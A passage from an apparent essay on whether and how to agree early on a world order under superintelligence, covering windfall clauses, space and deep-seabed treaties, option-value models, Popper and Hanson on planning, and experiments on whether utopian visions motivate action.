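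They also have an argument for sharing that does not depend on uncertainty. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still bear her share of the risk that superintelligence destroys humanity, so fairness requires that she get some of the benefit if things go well. This would be just as true after everyone knew who had won, but the winner might no longer care.

Late agreements may also be less genuine. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into accepting almost any deal. If one side had such a system, the other side's signature would be little evidence of real consent.

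### The windfall clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) turn the idea into a contract. AI firms would bind themselves now to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous (roughly, more than 1% of gross world product in a year). In an illustrative version, a firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of gross world product, so it would have owed nothing. A firm that made $5 trillion in profit in 2060, in 2010 dollars, would owe about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits.

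The clause is cheap to sign only while a windfall is unlikely. Suppose a firm thinks it has a 1% chance of owing that $488 billion in thirty years, and discounts the future at 7% a year. The promise then costs it about $640 million today. If the chance rises to 50% and the date is five years away, the same promise costs about $174 billion. O'Keefe and his co-authors expect signatories to gain goodwill, easier recruitment and some protection against expropriation. Those benefits might well be worth $640 million, but hardly $174 billion. They therefore describe the project as time-sensitive.

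They also point out that managers owe a duty to shareholders, so a firm's willingness to sign is evidence that it does not expect a windfall. This is a problem because the clause may mainly attract firms that will never have to pay.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, suggest that a windfall clause, in which firms promise to give away much of the prize if they win the race to transformative AI, should take effect only if every competitor signs. They model a race in which each firm decides how much speed to give up for safety. The firm with the highest score (its capability minus its safety) wins, and if it has been careless, a disaster may destroy the prize for everyone. The clause makes winning matter less, so firms can be more careful. In an example with two firms, both benefit from pledging the entire prize before they know who leads, provided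 they value the donations at least about 60% as much as keeping the money.

Bova and his co-authors also consider what happens when the firms learn who is ahead. In their model, the leader often still wants a clause because a rival close behind would otherwise force it to cut corners, whereas the simple bargain above suggests that it would refuse a generous deal. They conclude that firms would rarely want to leave a clause they had signed early, although the winner would want weaker terms.

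This encouraging result applies only to close races. A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe and still win would be better off without the clause. On the model's assumptions, the leader is that far ahead in about 56% of cases in the two-firm example. The result therefore does not apply to a firm or state with a decisive strategic advantage.

### Whether the winner would keep its word

A firm that owed money under the clause would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might find loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges. They suggest giving the body that distributes the money a stake in the firm and access to any AI that would help the firm in court. They also want small payments to begin well before a windfall, so the firm gets used to paying and cannot easily deny later that it meant to be bound.

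These precautions are sensible against a very rich company, but they would not work against a singleton, which could ignore the court. An early agreement about a singleton would have to affect how people build it, for example by determining whose instructions its AI systems obey. MacAskill imagines AI armies loyal to a treaty, which would be one way to do this. Signing early is not enough, because the parties would also need to put such a system in place before either had an overwhelming lead.

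Even a well-built agreement might not last until the outcome is known. Bostrom and colleagues warn that existing agreements may weaken when technology changes very fast, so they include continuity among their aims. They want the present order to remain stable enough for people to make bargains while the outcome is uncertain and benefit from them afterwards.

### Whether the veil has already gone

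The leading countries in AI are already known, and Forethought discusses how the United States could maintain or increase its current advantage. A government that knows it leads may see no reason to bargain as if it didn't know, and Buchanan's method does not require it to.

But a party can be in the lead without being 85% sure of winning. The parties can also make the rules more general and longer-lasting, which Brennan and Buchanan think increases uncertainty. A country that expects to build the best AI next year may have little idea whether it will lead in the technology that matters in thirty years.

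Individuals also face more uncertainty than states do. A president who is confident that the country will win cannot be sure of still being in office when it does. Ordinary citizens are in a worse position because, as Forethought argues, even a democracy could become autocratic once its economy and army no longer need human labour. Citizens of the leading country might therefore want limits on the winner for much the same reasons as foreigners, though their government might not listen to them.

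If a government is almost certain to win and would use the victory selfishly, uncertainty about the outcome gives it no reason to agree in advance. The only argument left is Rawls's veil of ignorance, which depends on the winner caring about justice.

### People who are not at the table

Uncertainty about who will hold power protects the parties from one another, but it does much less for anyone else. For example, two powers that split 100 units equally have been fair to each other, but may have left nothing for people born later.

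Vermeule (2001), in the *Yale Law Journal*, suggests that if a decision will matter for long enough, people cannot predict what their descendants will be like, so they don't know whose interests to favour even if they want to favour their own family. Someone writing a constitution for the next 200 years has a somewhat selfish reason to protect the poor, because their own descendants may be poor.

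This reasoning protects only groups that one's descendants might belong to. Forethought expects almost all future beings to be digital, and people who do not think of such beings as their descendants have no family reason to protect them. Everyone making the agreement might even benefit from owning them. Early agreement could then lock in an injustice that all the parties liked, even though none of them knew who would win.

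### Terms that stop fitting

An early agreement may also rest on assumptions that turn out to be false. Bostrom and colleagues describe how "one person, one vote", a seemingly safe principle for a world constitution, might fail if digital minds could vote and copy themselves. Anyone rich enough could create more voters, so the rule would give power to the people it was supposed to restrain.

OpenAI, for example, used to cap its investors' returns at up to 100 times their investment, with any further profits going to the nonprofit that controls it. In May 2025 it announced that it would drop the cap, explaining that this structure had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many. OpenAI's *Our structure* (October 2025) describes an arrangement in which the nonprofit holds ordinary shares and all shareholders gain in proportion to their holdings.

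The explanation may well be sincere, since the facts had changed. But by then very large profits were also easier to imagine, so the cap had become more expensive to keep. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a party is correcting an outdated term or escaping a promise, and a future winner could always claim to be correcting an outdated term.

One solution is to let agreements expire. Forethought cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every constitution naturally lapses after 19 years. It also cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements started after five years, and the new agreements came into force four years later. The time limit helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

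Expiry dates partly conflict with the veil. Brennan and Buchanan's farmer can't work out his interests because the rule will last a long time. If a rule will last only five years, a leader can make a good guess about who will benefit. Intelsat fits this quite well. Its interim terms gave the United States a majority of the votes, and the other members could tolerate this because it was temporary. So expiry dates may make unequal terms acceptable without making equal terms any easier to get.

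### Two treaties about space

Governments have twice tried to settle principles for the Moon before anyone could exploit it. The first attempt was the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had both put people into orbit and landed probes gently on the Moon, but neither could be sure which would be first to land people there. The treaty requires countries to explore and use space for the benefit of all, bans nuclear weapons from orbit, and bars states from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body. More than 110 countries have joined, including the United States, Russia and China.

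The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is roughly what the veil of uncertainty would predict. Each superpower gave up lunar territory it might have won in exchange for not losing it to the other. But neither gave up much, because neither could have done much with that territory in 1967, and they left unclear who would own extracted resources.

The Moon Agreement, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1979, goes further. It makes the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind", a phrase diplomats were also applying to the deep seabed. When mining is about to become feasible, the parties must set up an international regime to govern it and share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries. Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, leaving only 17 parties, and the United States, Russia and China never joined.

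Twelve Americans had walked on the Moon by 1979, but nobody was close to mining it. The second treaty still did much worse than the first, so a distant prize was not enough to produce agreement. The reason may be that people could already guess which countries would be able to mine, even though they had no idea when. The duty to share would fall mostly on those few countries and benefit all the others. For the argument about singletons, this suggests that uncertainty about when someone will win helps agreement much less than uncertainty about who will win.

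The Moon Agreement also required more of its parties and was more specific. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, and two treaties are a tiny sample.

The 1967 principles have survived, but their meaning is in dispute. No state has claimed sovereignty over any part of the Moon, but a 2015 American law lets US citizens own resources they extract in space. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, treat extraction as compatible with the ban on national claims. More than 50 countries had signed them by 2025. In August 2025 NASA's acting administrator warned that the first country to put a nuclear reactor on the Moon might declare a "keep-out zone" around it. A UN working group is still drafting recommended principles on space resources, under a mandate that runs until 2027.

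Forethought notes that it is still unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, and fears that whoever takes the resources first will keep them. It suggests that new space laws include a clause making any claim to resources beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Such a clause might meet little resistance now, since hardly anyone expects to travel that far soon. The treaty's history suggests that the clause would probably survive until someone could make the journey, but that the first country able to do so would have a strong reason to interpret it narrowly.

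## What is lost by deciding too soon

People who settle on a world order early are more likely to make a mistake because they know less about what a good order looks like, although not knowing who will win may make them fairer to one another. If the choice is permanent, they would do better to wait and learn, provided they can still choose afterwards.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is the added value of keeping a choice open when one may learn more before making it. Two papers from 1974 developed the version that matters here. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop or preserve a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much later generations will value it. Nobody can restore the wilderness after developing it, but an owner who preserves it can still develop it later. Henry (1974), in *Investment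 decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners often replace each uncertain benefit with its average and then pick the option with the highest total. Henry proved that this method leads them to make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. They overlook the fact that they will know more later and can use that knowledge only if the forest is still standing.

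According to the OECD, this kind of value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn. If the planners will never find out what the forest is worth, they may as well decide today. The choice of a permanent world order is uncertain and irreversible, but how much people learn by waiting depends on what they do in the meantime.

A small model shows how much the learning matters. Suppose there are two possible constitutions for a singleton, each equally likely to be the right one. The right one is worth 100 and the wrong one 0, so choosing now is worth 50 on average. Waiting will reveal the answer, but with probability q some default order worth 20 will set in first. Waiting is then worth

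(1 − q) × 100 + q × 20 = 100 − 80q,

which is more than 50 as long as q is below 62.5%. So people should wait even if they will probably lose the chance to choose.

That limit is surprisingly high because in the model they learn the answer for certain. If the later choice is right only 70% of the time, waiting is worth 70 − 50q and the limit falls to 40%.

| How often the later choice is right | Waiting is better while q is below |
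|---|---|
| 100% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 50% | never |

Economists use "option value" for two different quantities, and confusing them exaggerates the case for delay. Suppose q is 30% and waiting reveals the answer. Waiting is then worth 76. It would be worth only 41 if people learned nothing, so the learning is worth 35. Choosing now is worth 50, so the net gain from waiting is 26. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that Arrow, Fisher and Henry's "quasi-option value" is the value of learning if one preserves (35 here), while the option value in the investment literature is the net value of preserving (26), which, unlike the first, accounts for the risk that the chance will pass.

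### What the model leaves out

Waiting is unusually easy to justify for wilderness, because it will normally still be there next year. But people who put off choosing a world order may find that someone else has chosen it, so delay can be irreversible too. Pollution raises the same difficulty. A government can't recover the money it spends on equipment to cut emissions, but it also can't take back the pollution released while it waits. Great uncertainty may then be a reason to act immediately.

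The result also depends on how good the default is. Here it is worth 20, better than the wrong constitution, which might be fair for a muddle in which several powers get by. If the default is instead a permanent tyranny worth −100, waiting is worth 100 − 200q and the limit falls to 25%.

The most important omission is that people can revise some early choices. Suppose people who choose wrongly now will discover their mistake and have a chance v of correcting it. Choosing now is then worth 50 + 50v, and waiting is better only while q is below 62.5% × (1 − v). This limit is about 31% if they have an even chance of correcting a mistake and 12.5% if the chance is 80%. If correction is certain, there is no reason to wait. A draft that people can easily change is therefore worth adopting early even if it is quite likely to be wrong, but adopting a permanent constitution early is justified only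 by much better evidence or a very serious risk of losing the opportunity to choose later.

The model also includes only two options, choosing and waiting, but people can study the constitutions while they wait. If that study raises the accuracy of the later choice from 70% to 90%, the limit rises from 40% to 57%, so good early research strengthens the case for postponing commitment. But people may be able to learn some things only by trying a constitution out, in which case they would learn less by waiting than the model assumes.

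### Three costs of a premature answer

An early answer can be wrong, become hard to change, and take effort away from more immediate problems. It may also lose allies or provoke rivals, depending on how other people react. The first three risks differ between private study, public advocacy and binding commitment.

An early decision may be morally wrong. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill argues that people in every generation have been confident that they knew what a perfect society would look like, and that their descendants have found them obviously wrong. His first example of an alleged utopia that now looks rather dystopian is Plato's *Republic*. He expects any utopia designed today to look abhorrent to more enlightened descendants. This may be too pessimistic, since some old ideals, such as religious toleration and the abolition of slavery, have lasted very well. But designs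 for whole societies seem to have aged worse than these proposals, which each aimed to end a particular wrong.

A designer may also make a factual error, such as assuming that each person has one mind and one vote, or that a certain industry will exist within twenty years. Factual errors are easier to detect than moral ones because events eventually expose them.

Both kinds of error do most of their damage after people have committed to a plan. A mistaken study that nobody acts on wastes little more than the time it took, and publishing it may help other people find the mistake. Advocacy is riskier, partly because it may persuade people to act on the mistake and partly because advocates tend to leave out the study's qualifications.

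Hardening, of which lock-in is the extreme case, can begin well before anybody signs a treaty. People who have spent ten years promoting a design have reputations, salaries and donors that depend on it, and they will find it awkward to say they now favour another. Researchers have similar attachments, though other researchers can advance their careers by refuting them. After commitment, officials with budgets and firms with contracts also have a stake in the design. In the model, hardening lowers v, so people may have to live with a mistake they would otherwise have corrected.

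The only loss that all three activities cause from the beginning is the effort they take. Study takes little, because a few people reading about constitutions take almost nothing from the world's efforts to prevent war. The loss may be larger than it looks if they would otherwise have worked on something scarce and urgent, such as methods for verifying an AI treaty. Negotiation takes much more effort because it occupies governments, and governments that have spent years on a premature treaty may have little patience left for a timely one.

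Taken together, these costs are a strong objection to early commitment, a moderate one to advocacy and a weak one to study.

### Popper on blueprints and repairs

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper made the classic case against planning a whole society. He contrasted "utopian engineering", in which planners decide what the ideal society is and then work towards it, with "piecemeal engineering", in which they look for the worst evils in existing society and try to remove them one at a time.

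Popper preferred the piecemeal method partly because it makes agreement easier. People who disagree about the ideal society can often agree that hunger or war is bad. He thought there was no rational way to settle a dispute between two ideals, so their supporters would resort to force.

He also thought that people learn more from small reforms. If a government introduces unemployment insurance and the results are bad, it can see roughly what went wrong and amend the scheme. If it changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. Rebuilding a whole society also requires a few people to have a great deal of power and to ignore many complaints from those whose lives they disrupt. Some of those complaints will be justified, so by ignoring them the planners lose the information they most need. The work may also take longer than a generation, and successors with a different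 ideal could make all the sacrifices pointless.

A world government seems especially vulnerable to these objections, because nobody can test a final world order in one small part of the world and compare it with the rest, the way a country can test a health scheme in one city. But Popper was arguing about which plans to carry out, and he did not object to blueprints for single institutions. His point about irreconcilable ideals also applies to advocating a plan, but very little of his case applies to studying one.

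MacAskill accepts much of this and calls the piecemeal view "protopianism", a word he takes from the futurist Kevin Kelly. He objects that it doesn't work when many huge problems arrive together, as he expects during the transition to superintelligence. Faster progress in AI might cure diseases and make everyone rich sooner, but it would leave less time to improve security, wisdom and the ability to coordinate. People can't solve these problems one by one because solving one makes another worse. If they take whichever benefit is nearest, they may damage the long-run future.

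Popper's rule for setting priorities was to deal with the most urgent evils first. That works well enough when problems are independent, but when they aren't, people need some view of the long run, so MacAskill's objection is a good one. They still need much less than a constitution for the world. To decide whether to slow down, it may be enough to believe that a permanent mistake would be worse than a delayed cure, and Popper's preference for mistakes that people can correct already supports that belief. MacAskill doesn't ask for a blueprint either. He wants society to aim for viatopia, a condition from which it could find its way to a very good future.

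### Hanson's warning about competence

Popper's planners fail partly because they are not very good at governing, but Robin Hanson worries about what would happen if they were. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that existing forms of government don't seem able to manage a whole world. They become less competent and less accountable as they grow, and many people would regard a world government as illegitimate. A world government of this kind would probably not last long, which limits the harm it could do.

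Hanson also invented futarchy, a system in which people vote on the outcomes they want and betting markets predict which policies would produce them. He hopes it would be far more competent than today's governments. If so, organisations could grow much larger, perhaps as large as a world government, and the future would depend greatly on the goal people had given it. A government with the goal of preserving itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents might be very effective at preventing rivals from rising. Meanwhile, its culture could drift, and people might live comfortably while their numbers shrank towards extinction.

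He doesn't conclude that world government must be bad. He thinks a large futarchy with a long-term goal that a collapsing civilisation could not achieve might be just what humanity needs to reach the stars. The same machinery would produce a good or bad result depending on whether people have chosen the right goal.

In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson applies the argument to a world with many societies. Those that direct competent government towards bad goals would go wrong faster, while others would do much better than before. He expects this variety to be useful in the long run, despite a painful transition, presumably because the successful societies would replace or influence the rest. Under a single world government, there would be no other societies to do this.

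However, competence is not always a reason to wait. Suppose it makes a planned order more extreme, so that the right constitution is still worth 100 but the wrong one is now worth −100, and choosing now is worth 0 on average. If the default is still a muddle worth 20, waiting is better at any value of q. But the default order could also become more competent. If it is a well-run bad government worth −60, waiting is worth 100 − 160q, which is better than choosing now only if q is below 62.5%, the same limit as before. Hanson's warning therefore supports delay mainly if the alternative to a planned world government is an incompetent one or none at all.

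The warning isn't specific to futarchy, because any technology that made global rule effective, including advanced AI, would make a mistaken goal more dangerous. This is a good reason not to treat the goal as settled merely because someone has found a workable way to pursue it. A competent world government may well be far off. Futarchy has never governed a country, and one reader replied that the UN, NATO and the EU are getting weaker.

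### The rules for the deep seabed

The international rules for mining the deep seabed are probably the best available test of setting detailed rules early. Governments wrote them before the industry existed and had to revise them before anyone used them.

Parts of the Pacific floor are covered with fist-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt and manganese. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction to be the common heritage of mankind, and the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea turned that principle into a detailed system. An International Seabed Authority would control all mining there, share the benefits, and have its own mining company, called the Enterprise.

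The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) reprints the original, highly detailed formula for limiting nickel production from the seabed, which was meant to protect developing countries with mines on land. Officials were to fit a trend line to the logarithms of world nickel consumption over the latest 15 years. Seabed miners could then supply the growth in consumption over the five years before the first commercial production, plus 60% of the growth after that. The Enterprise would get the first 38,000 tonnes, and no single operation could produce more than 46,500 tonnes a year.

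Suppose consumption started at a million tonnes and grew by 3% a year. Five years into the seabed industry's life, the ceiling would be about 270,000 tonnes, enough for the Enterprise's share and about five other mines of the largest permitted size. In 1982 nobody had run a commercial seabed mine.

Several industrial countries refused to join, and in July 1990 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, opened informal talks to win them over. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, he pointed out that commercial mining was now not expected until the next century, later than the negotiators had envisaged, and that many countries had more faith in markets than before. The talks identified nine problem areas. For production limits, the compensation fund and the financial terms of contracts, the participants agreed that it was "neither necessary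 nor prudent" to write new detailed rules. Instead, they agreed on general principles to apply when mining was imminent.

The General Assembly adopted the resulting agreement in July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions (United Nations, *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, 1994). It abolished the nickel ceiling, the compulsory transfer of technology and the obligation on member states to finance the Enterprise's first mine. The Authority would follow an "evolutionary approach", setting up its organs as they became necessary, and members could review the system at any time (Centre for International Law, *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, 2019). Brown (1995), in *The 1994 Agreement on the Implementation of Part XI*, judged that this amounted to a substantial amendment of the 1982 system and removed the obstacle to the main industrial powers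 joining.

As of its July 2026 meetings, the International Seabed Authority had never authorised commercial mining, according to RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026). Its mining code is unfinished, negotiations will continue into 2027, and the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining body, is "still in development". A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) lists benefit-sharing, liability and environmental compensation among the unresolved issues. Blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reports that members have also repeatedly postponed a review of the Authority, and more than 45 countries now want a moratorium.

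Meanwhile the United States, which never ratified the convention, is preparing to license mining on its own. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) explains that the government is relying on a 1980 law that Congress intended as an interim measure while the convention was being negotiated. In January 2026 the responsible agency issued a rule that speeds up applications, and an American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied the next day. The subsidiary wants to mine 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor, including some areas that its sister companies are exploring under contracts with the Authority. The Metals Company expects a decision on certification, a major step towards the permit, by mid-December, according to its *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026).

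### Did the early detail do harm?

The nickel ceiling harmed no miners, because no one was mining. The main damage was political, since the 1982 rules kept important countries out for twelve years. It is hard to judge how much lasting harm this did. The 1994 agreement offered the United States, as the largest economy at the time, a reserved seat on the Authority's 36-member Council if it joined, but it still stayed out. The early quarrel may have hardened American opposition. But the American law dates from two years before the convention, so the United States was already preparing to act alone before the final text existed.

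The detail did turn out to be fairly easy to revise. Nobody was yet earning money from the 1982 rules, and the convention did not come into force until November 1994. Its sixtieth ratification, a year earlier, set that date and gave the talks some urgency. The countries outside the convention also had bargaining power, because the members wanted their money and participation. This is encouraging about revising early drafts, but much less so about revising a finished singleton, which would have no powerful outsiders to bargain with.

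The rules have since become harder to revise. Under the 1994 terms, which ChanRobles Virtual Law Library reproduces, the Authority may change its system of payments as circumstances change, but the changes apply to an existing contract only if the contractor agrees. Companies already have a stake in their contracts, although the industry has not yet sold any metal. Two subsidiaries of The Metals Company have held exploration contracts since 2011 and 2012, and they are now suing the Authority over its inquiries into whether they have complied.

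Some of the early detail turned out to be useful. The convention set up a special court, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which heard its first case between opposing parties in 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) reports that in July the judges unanimously ordered the Authority to give the two companies the information they had requested about the inquiries. The court's designers needed to predict only that people would have disputes, not the price of nickel or the date of the first mine. The principle of common heritage has also lasted, and the 1994 agreement expressly protects it from amendment. Most of the rules that failed depended on economic forecasts or specified what particular countries would have to give up.

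The seabed example gives less support to those who would rather wait. The negotiators of the early 1990s dropped environmental protection from their list of problems because they no longer considered it controversial, and it is now the main reason for the proposed moratorium. The Spokesman-Review's *Can nations agree how to mine the sea?* cites a study of one of The Metals Company's tests, which found that collecting nodules could reduce the abundance and diversity of seabed life by 30%. Thirty-two years of waiting have produced better information but no agreement, and a default has begun to form outside the Authority. In the model, q includes the chance that the people who are waiting never decide.

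The 1994 drafters anticipated this problem. If a country whose company intends to mine asks for the rules, the Council must complete them within two years. If it fails, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" a pending application, using the convention's general principles. The drafters postponed the details but decided in advance what would happen if the details weren't settled in time. Their default is arguably too generous to miners, and it can't bind a country that never joined. But they could specify it early without forecasting the nickel market.

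## Whether a picture of the goal wins supporters

Even a plan for the world with good terms needs other people to carry it out. Supporters of early planning often assume that a clear and attractive account of the goal will win those people over. It may, but support ranges from approval, which takes a few seconds, through motivation, which is an intention to do something, to action, which means giving up time, money or political capital. Only action counts as mobilisation. Most of the evidence concerns approval and motivation, so it is easy to overestimate what it shows about mobilisation.

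### What a movement has to explain

The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford argued in 1988 that a movement's account of itself has three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and who or what is to blame. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy. Motivational framing gives people a reason to act themselves, such as the urgency of the problem or the difference their help would make. Snow and Benford thought a movement mobilises people best when it does all three well and they fit together.

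A description of a future world order is mostly prognostic, meaning that it proposes a remedy. People can like a remedy without seeing the problem it is meant to solve, and this may be true of global democracy. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* reports a survey of about 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2018 and 2021. Most respondents did not see global governance as highly undemocratic, although many scholars consider its lack of democracy a serious problem. A campaign for a world parliament as the solution would first have to persuade people that the problem exists. War or climate change would be an easier place to start. Bostrom's worry about evolution among uploads would be much harder, since nobody has yet experienced any part of that problem.

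It is hard to motivate people with any goal as large as a singleton. If a good world order arrives, everyone will benefit, including people who did nothing, and one person's effort will almost never decide whether it arrives. Movements with smaller goals have the same difficulty, but they can usually point to a vote or a strike where the number of people taking part clearly matters.

### Dafoe's beacon

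The most hopeful claim comes from Dafoe, who suggests that if researchers could design a model of AI governance that was appealing, realistic, robust and self-enforcing, it might serve as a "beacon" to guide rivals out of a race. The remaining problem would be working out the steps to get there. Elsewhere in his agenda, he lists broad agreement on what a deal should contain as one of the conditions that make cooperation on AI more likely. He thinks the parties are more likely to agree if the terms are simple, appealing and stable.

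A small example shows when a beacon would work. Suppose two powers each decide whether to cooperate or race, with these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 4 |

If a power thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 10p and racing is worth 6p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 2p. Cooperating is better when p is above 50%. If each power puts p at 40%, both will race, even though both would do better if both cooperated. If both found a proposal attractive, and each knew that the other did, p might rise to 60%. Both would then cooperate, even though the payoffs were the same.

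Suppose instead that a power which races while its rival holds back gets 12 rather than 6. Racing is then worth 4 + 8p, which is more than the 10p from holding back, whatever the value of p. Greater trust doesn't help, because each power would exploit it. The proposal would have to change the payoffs, either by making cheating less rewarding or by showing that cooperation is worth more than the parties had thought. If they came to value mutual cooperation at 15, they would cooperate whenever p was above about 57%. So it matters that Dafoe's model be self-enforcing as well as appealing.

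Dafoe doesn't expect anyone to produce a workable design soon, but he thinks a simple vision of the benefits of cooperation could be extremely useful in the meantime. He argues that if AI could bring enormous benefits when developed safely and enormous harm otherwise, it is foolish for countries to quarrel over their shares when doing so makes safe development less likely. In a footnote he tentatively suggests the name "Paretotopia", after "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

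In the example, such a vision would raise the value of cooperation but would not make cheating less profitable. It might be enough where the temptation to cheat is modest. Where a decisive strategic advantage is at stake, the temptation could be overwhelming, and governments might race even if they sincerely admire the vision. Dafoe offers no evidence that a vision raises the value of cooperation, and he describes ideal governance as the least developed part of his agenda.

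### Whether a vision can put people off

Pictures of an ideal future could plausibly also discourage people. A description that doesn't explain how to get there may sound peculiar, or only make readers gloomy about how far away it is. Advocates might do better to talk about catastrophe, since nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but people disagree about what would be good.

A description of the goal doesn't have to explain how to reach it, because other people can work that out. Even a rough description can help them choose between policies. For example, someone who hopes that machines will eventually do all the work has a reason to develop a universal basic income, while someone who hopes they will take only the dull jobs has more reason to promote AI that works alongside people.

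Some people respond to fear of catastrophe and others to hope, so a movement can use both. In 1840 the French socialist Étienne Cabet published a novel about an ideal country called Icaria, and hope later led some of his readers to cross the Atlantic and found communities based on it. Such examples are weak evidence, though, because the utopian novels that nobody acted on are much easier to forget.

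A harder problem is that any honest and detailed account of life after advanced AI will probably seem bizarre. A learned monk in the year 1000 would have struggled to believe in a country with an elected government, women judges and respectable people who lend at interest, and AI might change society at least as much. An account that stays close to present institutions will sound more sensible but leave out much of what makes a singleton worth discussing, such as digital minds, permanent institutions and the settlement of space. Advocates who include these things may look unserious, and so may people working on related but more ordinary problems.

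Some visions are at least more popular than others. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-run future, sketched several utopias and ran a small poll on which of them people would most like to live in. In one, which resembled the ideas of the philosopher Robert Nozick, everyone is rich and can do as they please unless they interfere with somebody else's life. It did much better than the less liberal alternatives. This suggests that a vision should leave plenty of room for different ways of living.

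However, the poll is little help to someone advocating a singleton. People were choosing a place to live, and the description of the winner concentrated on what its inhabitants could do. Something would have to stop those inhabitants from interfering with one another, but respondents were not asked to accept an authority that nobody could challenge. A singleton might alarm them once they heard how it worked, even if it provided the life they chose.

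### Experiments on imagining a better society

In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) ran three studies to test whether thinking about an ideal society makes people more willing to change their own. The first was correlational and used two American samples and one British sample, each of 101 to 138 people. People who were keener on utopian thinking had stronger intentions to work for social change. They were also keener on escapism, though this may only mean that they liked using their imagination.

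The second was an experiment with 201 Americans. Three groups wrote about the best society they could imagine, and a control group did not. Everyone then rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, how much they wanted to do things such as volunteering or donating to a cause. The people who had imagined a utopia averaged 4.76 and the control group 4.34. Dividing this gap by the typical spread of individual scores gives a standard measure of effect size, d, of 0.34, which is fairly small. The exercise had a somewhat larger effect on how fair people thought their present society was, making them more critical of it (d = −0.50).

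In the third study, with 197 Americans, the order of the writing mattered. People who described their utopia and then their present society had stronger intentions to act than the control groups, as did people who described only a utopia. People who described the present first did not differ from the controls. Fernando, Burden and their colleagues think that an ideal becomes a goal when people compare the present with it. Advocates might therefore do better to end a speech with today's problems than with an ideal future, but this rests on one study with about 40 people in each group.

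These results are encouraging but fragile. The researchers calculated that their experiments had only a 56% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.3, so a study of the same size could easily miss it. The experiments also measured intentions, not behaviour. More importantly for anyone designing a singleton, the participants invented their own utopias and did not have to accept a stranger's. An advocate has to persuade many people to want the same society, and the experiments did not test that.

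A later team tried a more specific goal. Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, recruited Americans who believed that humans were at least partly causing climate change. Some chose pictures and wrote for at least three minutes about a future in which people had largely dealt with it. Others did the same for a future in which they had not. The first study had 413 participants. The second had 440, and the researchers registered their predictions beforehand and added a group who thought about the present state of the climate. The average intentions to take part in climate action, out of 7, were:

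| What people did first | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined a good future | 4.01 | 3.62 |
| Imagined a bad future | 3.80 | 3.96 |
| Thought about the present | not included | 3.93 |
| No task | 3.63 | 3.35 |

In the first study, imagining a good future clearly helped. In the second, Daysh and colleagues found no overall effect. People who had imagined a good future scored 0.27 above those who had done nothing and 0.31 below those who had thought about the present, but with groups of this size, either difference could be due to chance.

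Participants' emotions help to explain the disappointing result. Imagining a good future made people more hopeful, as the team had predicted, but they were also much less afraid than those who had thought about the present (3.39 against 4.22). Fear was more closely related to intentions than hope was, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.18. A pleasant picture may therefore take the place of a frightening one that would have motivated people more. This matters for a singleton because the argument for one depends heavily on dangers. A campaign that described only the world afterwards might lose more support by reducing fear than it gained by raising hope.

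### When a fantasy takes the place of effort

An attractive picture might even reduce effort directly. Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, argue that people who vividly imagine having what they want partly enjoy it already, and so relax. They tested this on American students:

- In the first experiment, 164 women imagined wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half went on imagining how good they looked, and the others began to question it. Systolic blood pressure, which rises when people prepare for effort, fell by 1.7 points in the first group and rose by 0.2 in the second.
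- In the second, 50 students imagined that a $200 essay prize would go either very well or badly for them. Those with the happy fantasy felt less energetic, at 2.18 on a five-point scale against 2.75.
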